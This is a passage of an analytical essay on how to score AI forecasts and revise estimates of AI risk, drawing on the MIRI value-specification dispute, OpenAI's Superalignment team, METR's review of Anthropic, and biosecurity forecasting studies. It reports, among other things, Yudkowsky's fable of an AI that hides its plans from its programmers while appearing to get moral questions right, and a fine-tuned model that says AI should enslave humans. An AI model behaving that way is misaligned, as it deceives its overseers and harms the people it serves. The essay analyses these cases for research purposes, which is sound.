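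The questions about value and hardness have a shifting baseline because they compare alignment with other problems in AI. As researchers solve those other problems, alignment can look harder by comparison even if its difficulty stays the same. The question about priority has a similar flaw, since its answers are relative to the priority society currently gives.

None of these answers can be scored as a forecast. The closest is a question the team added in 2023, about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of the 912 respondents gave this better than even odds. That forecast has a date and a probability, but grading it will require an independent way to find out what the true reasons were, and finding one is an unsolved part of alignment.

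The answers about losing control were also unstable. The median answer was 5% for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but 10% for the probability that *human inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is a special case of it.

### Did language models refute the early warnings?

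Without forecasts to score, people argue about what old texts meant. One well-documented dispute concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. In October 2023, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's writers had expected trouble both in specifying human values and in making an AI care about those values. Specifying values would mean producing a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would.

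GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. He thought that specifying human values had proved easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment as a whole somewhat easier, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

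Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right aims into its preferences, because human values are complicated and a great deal has to go in correctly. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and his essay explicitly says he is not making that accusation.

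#### Understanding and caring

The older texts mostly support Yudkowsky on what a superintelligence would understand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) wrote that a system smart enough to work out what people intended is "not compelled to act accordingly". He pointed out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. MIRI released the paper on 29 January 2015 (*New report*, 2015). In a 2013 essay that Barnett quotes, MIRI's Rob Bensinger warned that a superintelligence would keep its programmers' flawed goal "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values".

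*Value is complex and fragile* (2012), an introduction for general readers, says, however, that a mind that did not evolve with us would lack our common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do". So at least one early version of the warning did sound like a claim about what an AI would not know, and readers who remember it that way are not misremembering.

#### Specifying what people want

The argument about specification centres on a 2007 story, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, a man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has a device that makes chosen outcomes more likely, but it doesn't accept English, so he tells it to maximise her distance from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window instead.

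In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story does not involve an AI and that its point is how much information an AI's goals would have to contain. The 2007 text partly supports this, since it concludes that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria". But the 2012 introduction used the same device to show readers what an advanced AI would be like, so applying the story to AI is not a recent misreading. The note is also weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky meant than the original text, because he added it seventeen years later, during a dispute.

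Barnett is right that MIRI presented specification as a serious problem of its own. Soares titled one section "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", and in another passage Barnett quotes, he wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". More recently, Soares wrote that he has "long said" that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, not choosing what to point it at. In a 2017 talk, however, he described the critical work as mostly designing a good way for AI to learn values and properly connecting the result to what the AI does, without saying that one was much harder than the other.

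Soares's 2015 paper also contains a more specific warning about learning values from examples. He observed that nobody can write down rules for recognising a cat, but a program can learn from labelled pictures, so perhaps an AI could learn values from labelled outcomes. He worried that such a system might fail to identify which gaps in its examples mattered. It might spend a week asking its programmers about wind patterns and another about elevation, and ask whether people need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest. A current language model would not make that mistake. But Soares added that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the answer, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that answer in the right way.

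Another of his warnings remains largely untested. Soares discussed a proposal to train a program to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, then have a powerful AI produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The AI would do best by making vast numbers of easily made animated dolls that the program would misclassify as happy people. GPT-4 is a far better judge than a smile detector, but its sensible answers to users don't show that it would remain reliable if a much more capable system searched for bad outcomes that GPT-4 rates as good.

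#### How much should anyone have updated?

MIRI's writers did make one clear mistake, about timing. In 2010 someone suggested to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he replied "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. They were wrong about capability, but whether having these language skills early also makes alignment easier depends on what developers can do with them. One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested making systems reason in text that people can read, and someone replied that this opened up new research but did not solve a major part of the problem.

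Other commenters tried to state the disagreement more precisely. If human values need a very long description, training is unlikely to instil them by chance. But a developer with a language model needs only a short instruction, such as "ask the model what is good". Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. A critic objected that "phone a random stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model built into the AI would have the same information as the rest of the system.

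Yudkowsky called the rise of deep learning a huge update against success at alignment, because nobody can see how such systems reach their answers, and the central role of language models a small update in favour. Someone who counts only the language models will therefore think that he should have become more optimistic, though the two updates together may suggest that he should have become more pessimistic.

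How much a chatbot's good behaviour should change someone's mind about the difficulty of alignment depends on how likely that behaviour was if alignment is hard. Suppose Ben initially thinks that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that GPT-4 had a 90% chance of behaving well if it is easy. If he also thinks that GPT-4 had a 60% chance of behaving well if alignment is hard, its good behaviour should raise his credence that alignment is easy from 50% to 60%. If he thinks that chance was only 20%, his credence should rise to 82%.

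Because everyone knew how GPT-4 behaved by October 2023, a pessimist would have been tempted to choose 60% and an optimist 20%. Some earlier evidence supports the pessimists' number. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016, Yudkowsky described programmers who build an AI to maximise smiles and keep correcting its mistakes. Eventually it learns to hide its plans from them. At that stage, according to the transcript in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, "the AGI seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right", and the programmers are delighted. So he had allowed for apparent success seven years before GPT-4. But he introduced the story as a fable and said it was not meant to be the most likely outcome, so we can't infer from it whether he would have said 60% or 20%.

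A few people in the dispute did say what would change their minds. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, wrote that he would become more optimistic if developers could stop users from tricking language models into breaking their rules, without filtering inputs or outputs. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. A year later, he stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording, and restated his target as a belief common around 2015 that an AI would follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally. Even that version depends on his memory of what people believed, because no survey of those beliefs exists.

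### OpenAI's four-year aim

OpenAI did set a date. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. A footnote gave a rough criterion for success: the team's evidence and arguments would have to convince the machine-learning and safety communities.

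The plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as people can, make sure it was trustworthy, and then have it work out how to align something much smarter. Leike told Filan that the team should have a good idea by mid-2025 of which techniques would make such a researcher trustworthy, and should have mostly finished building one by mid-2026. The team would spend the last year on aligning superintelligence. He considered the problem "very tractable" and had grown much more optimistic over the previous two years.

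Sceptics also recorded their views at the time. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

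The deadline is July 2027, so the aim has not formally failed. But in October 2026 METR found that Anthropic's evidence was not good enough to confidently rule out misalignment even in current models. If outside experts are unconvinced about those models, they are very unlikely to be convinced about superintelligence by the deadline.

Missing the goal would still be weak evidence of how hard alignment is. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and gave no probability of reaching it, so nobody can calculate how surprising a failure would be. The team also broke up over priorities and resources, not over the weakness Mowshowitz had pointed to. Leike had said in advance that the work might take longer if AI systems weren't capable enough to help, but that excuse has weakened as OpenAI's agents have become much better at its researchers' tasks.

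### Results that both camps can claim

Two publications from 2026 show how easily optimists and pessimists can both claim they were right. In May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to almost zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

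An optimist can say that good values spread from one situation to another, which Barnett thought likely when he wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that alignment "generalizes well". A pessimist can point to the failure of direct training and to Yudkowsky's 2016 warning that correcting an AI's faults one at a time would only make it appear to work.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Pessimists take the review to mean that nobody can verify alignment and that the models are safe only because their capabilities are limited, while optimists take it as an independent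 evaluator's agreement that the risk is low.

Both may be remembering correctly. Their views were vague enough to fit either result, so neither result would be strong evidence for one view over the other. Suppose that before *Teaching Claude Why* came out, optimists had given a 60% chance that training a model to give ethical advice would nearly eliminate its own misbehaviour on a different kind of test, and pessimists had given 20%. The result would have favoured the optimists by three to one. If both groups had said 60%, it would have favoured neither, whatever they said afterwards.

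### Asking researchers before publication

The best way found so far to collect such numbers is to ask people about a result while only its authors know it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) did a version of this. The researchers had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or praised Nazi leaders. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

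Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

That record matters because the finding is easy to explain afterwards. A model that learns to slip flaws into people's code may be learning to act like a malicious person, and a malicious person would also give bad advice. A reader who sees the result and the explanation together may well think it was predictable, but the specialists surveyed, who saw only a description of the experiment, did not expect it. Mixing real results with invented ones also keeps respondents from working out which answer the researchers want, a problem that affected some of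 the hindsight experiments.

But a rating of "highly surprising" can't be converted into bits, and it depends on what else is on the list. Probabilities would be more useful. Suppose Ana's team gives 40 researchers ten statements about its experiments, tells them that five are true, and asks for the probability of each. If they give the true statements 25% on average and the false ones 45%, their intuitions about alignment were worse than guessing on this list. If every researcher gave exactly those numbers, the Brier score would be 0.38, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

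Ana's team could also ask each researcher beforehand how hard they think alignment will be, and compare the two camps' forecasts. After publication, the team could ask a new group what they would have said without knowing the results. If that group says 60% for the true statements, the 35-point gap between their answer and the original forecasts directly measures hindsight bias about alignment, which none of the classic experiments does.

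The remaining weakness is selection bias. Researchers have most reason to run such a survey when they already think they have found something startling, so a collection of these surveys would overstate how often results surprise the field. Researchers can also choose invented results that make the real one stand out. Both problems shrink if a laboratory collects forecasts for every experiment in a series before running any of them, since nobody then knows which results will be worth announcing.

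## Using the corrected record in present estimates of risk

Archived forecasts show that many people underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance, but almost no comparable record exists for alignment. Anyone who uses these forecasts to revise an estimate of AI risk first has to separate the part of the estimate that depends on capabilities from the part that doesn't.

### Splitting an estimate in two

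Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2040 AI will be able to run a research laboratory without human help. If it can, she thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe. Leaving aside catastrophes that don't require this capability, her estimate of the risk is

30% × 5% = 1.5%

After reading the archived forecasts, Ana decides that people who reason as she does have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, and she raises the first number to 60%. This doubles her estimate of the risk to 3%. She has no reason to change the 5%, because the forecasts she read were about test scores and medals, not what happens once a dangerous system exists.

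The 5% also limits how far this correction can go. Even if Ana became certain that the capability would arrive by 2040, she would estimate the risk at only 5%. Ben agrees with her about the 5% but already gave the capability a 90% chance, so his estimate can rise only from 4.5% to 5%. Someone who concludes from slow forecasts that the risk is 20% must believe that the capability would bring at least a 20% chance of catastrophe, and needs separate grounds for that.

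The chance of catastrophe may depend on when a capability arrives, because early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Ana's 30% might consist of a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, with a 7% chance of catastrophe if it arrives then, and a 20% chance of arrival in the 2030s, with a 4% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is still 1.5%. If she now gives a 40% chance to arrival by 2030 and 20% to the 2030s, the total is 3.6% instead of 3%. The extra 0.6 points come from her assumption that earlier arrival is more dangerous. That assumption is plausible, but the archived forecasts provide no evidence for it, so she should state it separately.

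### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to a summary of the results on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

Slower expectations about capabilities can explain only a small part of that gap. The superforecasters' median date for a single AI system passing the tournament's four tests of general ability was 2060, so they thought such a system more likely than not to exist well before 2100. If that is the capability that matters, they had already given it more than a 50% chance. Raising this to 100% would less than double their extinction estimate, leaving it below 0.76%. Most of the gap would then come from different views of what happens after powerful AI arrives. (Someone who thinks extinction would require a far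 more capable system could attribute more of it to timing.)

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions differed from the others in their views about long-term risk. It divided all participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is so far "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible".

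Accuracy may still be relevant. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the accuracy scores are a poor measure of foresight about it. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. People with good judgement about AI benchmarks may also have good judgement about AI risk, but the tournament provides no evidence that they do.

In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. One reason is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected artificial general intelligence within about six years, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take decades. They disagree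 largely about how closely benchmarks track progress towards artificial general intelligence, which accurate benchmark forecasts can't resolve.

Three-quarters of the survey's respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for several benchmarks were good, but that is no reason to trust their estimates of this risk, which depends on what happens after high-level machine intelligence arrives.

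### From test scores to extinction

The experts in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by a factor of 2.3 for the MATH score, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad gold medal. Multiplying these factors gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups would average their extinction estimates, 0.38% and the experts' 3%, to get 1.7%. If the odds of 65 to 1 also applied to extinction, the reader would give the experts over 98% of the weight, and the estimate would rise to almost 3%.

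But multiplying the ratios treats the four outcomes as independent tests, even though all of them depended on how fast developers improved language models. If they count as one test, the geometric mean of the ratios, 2.8 to 1, is a fairer summary. The experts then get 74% of the weight, and the estimate is 2.3%. The Institute could score the gold medal by 2025 only because it came early. Leaving it out reduces the product of the ratios from 65 to 17 and the geometric mean from 2.8 to 2.6.

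The odds of 2.8 to 1 favour the experts only as forecasters of AI benchmark scores. They apply to extinction forecasts only if whatever made the experts right about the scores also makes them right about the effects of powerful AI. The experts' worse forecasts on climate technology give some reason to doubt this. If specialists tend to expect dramatic change in whatever they study, that could explain both the AI experts' better benchmark forecasts and their higher extinction estimates. The benchmark results would then be no evidence about extinction.

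A more defensible use of the odds is to weight the two groups' forecasts of other capabilities. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, and weighting them 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favor gives about 7%. Anyone forecasting today has four more years of evidence and shouldn't rely on either number, but this method at least compares forecasts of the same kind.

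### Asking about harm if a capability arrives

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It is a sounder way to connect capabilities with harm because the forecaster says in advance how much a capability would change their estimate of the risk, so nobody has to guess after it arrives.

#### A virology test and an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

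Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to do this, but the Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Readers can correct the capability forecast without adding a new opinion about danger, because the experts themselves had estimated the risk if AI met the condition. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if the condition was met must have thought the condition was at most 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI met the condition, that person's own figures implied a risk five times as high.

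If AI matches virologists by 2026, it will probably have advanced in many other ways too, and the conditional figure of 1.5% reflects all of those advances. It is the right number for someone updating on the news, but it overstates how much stopping AI from passing that particular test would reduce the risk.

The estimates also depended heavily on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

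#### A trial with novices

Forecasters can also be wrong about how much practical difference a capability makes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

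The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. For the AI group, superforecasters expected 16% and virologists expected 40%. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) completed all three. With numbers this small, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But if the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about twenty people should have succeeded.

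Forecasters expected AI to pass the written virology test much later than it did, but they also greatly overestimated how much it would help novices. A reader who knew only that people underestimate AI would have raised the 27% estimate, making it less accurate.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

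Their starting figure is puzzling. They gave it after August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists, yet it was the same 0.3% that the earlier panel had given before being asked to assume that an AI would do so. The panels had different members and the wording differed slightly, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The later forecasters may have given the virology test less weight, or many of them may not have known the result. To find out whether people revise their estimates as they said they would, researchers would need to ask the same people again.

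The second panel also estimated the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Its median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A repeat would therefore test their view of the capability within months, even if no epidemic occurred.

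In 2025, however, OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high, which most AI Digest respondents had not expected. Epoch AI concludes that the respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The trial is more direct evidence about novices in a laboratory, but it covers only three tasks, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

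#### Faster AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in 2025 to find out which results would bring disagreeing forecasters' views closer together. They asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold, meaning that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power that developers use with improvements in their algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power and halves the amount needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold.

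| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Most of the disagreement about acceleration disappeared under this condition, and nearly all of the change in views came from the superforecasters. Many participants already expected a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, by 2027. Such a score would therefore have been much less informative, since a result can change someone's mind only if they were unsure it would happen.

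The two groups still disagreed widely about harm. They also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap stayed about as wide in relative terms. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant general intelligence had arrived and doubted that energy use would be transformed, citing physical and technical barriers and the likelihood of human intervention.

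With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the percentages are only suggestive. But they show how two people could agree completely about the speed of AI research and still give very different estimates of risk.

### Correcting the same forecast twice

Before adjusting someone's forecast for past errors, a reader should find out whether the forecaster has already done so. Suppose Ana gave a capability a 30% chance in 2022, then saw AI beat several of her predictions and raised her estimate to 50%. Her odds went from 3:7 to even, a factor of 7/3. If Ben finds the same missed predictions in an archive and multiplies her odds by 7/3 again, he gets 70%. With a 5% chance of catastrophe given the capability, Ana's risk estimate is 2.5% and Ben's is 3.5%, only because he counted her old errors a second time.

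Lifland made this kind of correction publicly in July 2022, when he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU" and moved his median date for very advanced AI from 2060 to about 2050. Anyone who shortens Lifland's later timelines because of those two benchmarks is repeating a correction he has already made.

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for artificial general intelligence. The last row of this table applies the change of about a year and a half that the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April.

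| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their dates both later and earlier, so no fixed correction would have suited their forecasts. Their reasons also differed in kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because of improvements in how the group modelled AI's effect on AI research rather than a disappointing year for AI. In April 2026, new measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5.

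The April update also accounted for the finding that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A reader who pushed the group's new dates later because of that finding would have corrected for it twice.

#### The revisions of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all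 tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, which is a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits.

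The new dates already include this surprise, so moving them earlier again because the group's model had been too slow would count it twice. The group may still have moved them by the wrong amount. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it. At 1.3 times, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This method is debatable because a model that gave the observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong in other ways, and they could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong. But their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the case for a much earlier date doesn't depend only on the filtered model.

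Other forecasters changed their minds at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that there are many sceptics. Because these revisions followed the same METR report, a reader who treats each as independent evidence may count one estimate several times. Christiano's forecast also includes a judgement about what AI systems would do with their abilities, which no measurement of research speed can confirm.

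A further correction is justified if a forecaster's *new* predictions keep missing in the same direction. If Ana registers twenty forecasts after her revision, the chance that fourteen or more outcomes land above her medians is about 6%, assuming her medians are unbiased and the outcomes are independent.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Not everyone thinks that earlier dates for AI capabilities mean earlier effects on the world. On the same day as the November update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit those effects more than progress in capabilities will. For example, even if AI finds new drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years because of safety risks and regulations. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. In an earlier essay,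 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still "normal" technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Most of the archived forecasts that AI has beaten concern tests with checkable answers. If running a laboratory depends on open-ended work, Ana has less reason to raise her estimate from 30% to as much as 60%.

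Slow institutions could offset her correction even if she raises her probability of the capability. Suppose her 5% chance of catastrophe given the capability is the product of a 25% chance that organisations put it to wide use by 2040 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. If Kapoor and colleagues persuade her to lower the 25% to 10%, her overall estimate becomes 60% × 10% × 20% = 1.2%. That is lower than the 1.5% she started with, although she now thinks the capability is twice as likely.

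This calculation works only for catastrophes that require wide use of AI. A small group could try to make a pathogen, or an AI system could escape control inside the company that built it, even if hospitals and ministries hadn't adopted AI. For risks like these, Ana should leave out the 25% and estimate the chance of catastrophe directly.

Slow institutions can also delay protection. In the 2025 biorisk study, one safeguard that brought the risk down to 0.4% was a law on screening orders, which legislatures must pass and companies must follow. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their view therefore gives good reason to expect slower economic change, but only limited reason to expect less danger.

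The forecasting record on real-world effects is mixed. The AI Digest respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, which suggests that customers adopted AI faster than even enthusiasts had predicted. The respondents also overestimated public concern about technology.

### Recording an estimate that someone can score

No one will be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, and smaller disasters are too rare to test most estimates. Suppose Ana puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and Ben puts it at 1.5%. A year without one favours Ana's estimate by only 1.012 to 1, and it would take about ninety such years to favour it by 3 to 1. A useful record therefore also needs predictions that can be checked sooner.

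1. Write down the date, the most capable AI systems considered, and any past forecasting errors the estimate already allows for.

2. Name a capability that someone can test, with a threshold, conditions and a deadline. Give the probability that AI reaches it.

3. Define the harm by something people can count, such as 100,000 deaths, and set a deadline. Give its probability if AI reaches the capability and its probability if it doesn't.

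4. State the assumptions about safeguards, how widely people will use the system, and whether anyone will deliberately slow development.

5. Choose one or two results due within the next two years that would change the estimate of harm, such as a repeat of the laboratory trial. Forecast each result, and write down what the risk estimate would become under each possible outcome.

6. Name the person who will judge the results, and store the record where nobody can alter it. Add later revisions as new entries, with the reasons for each.
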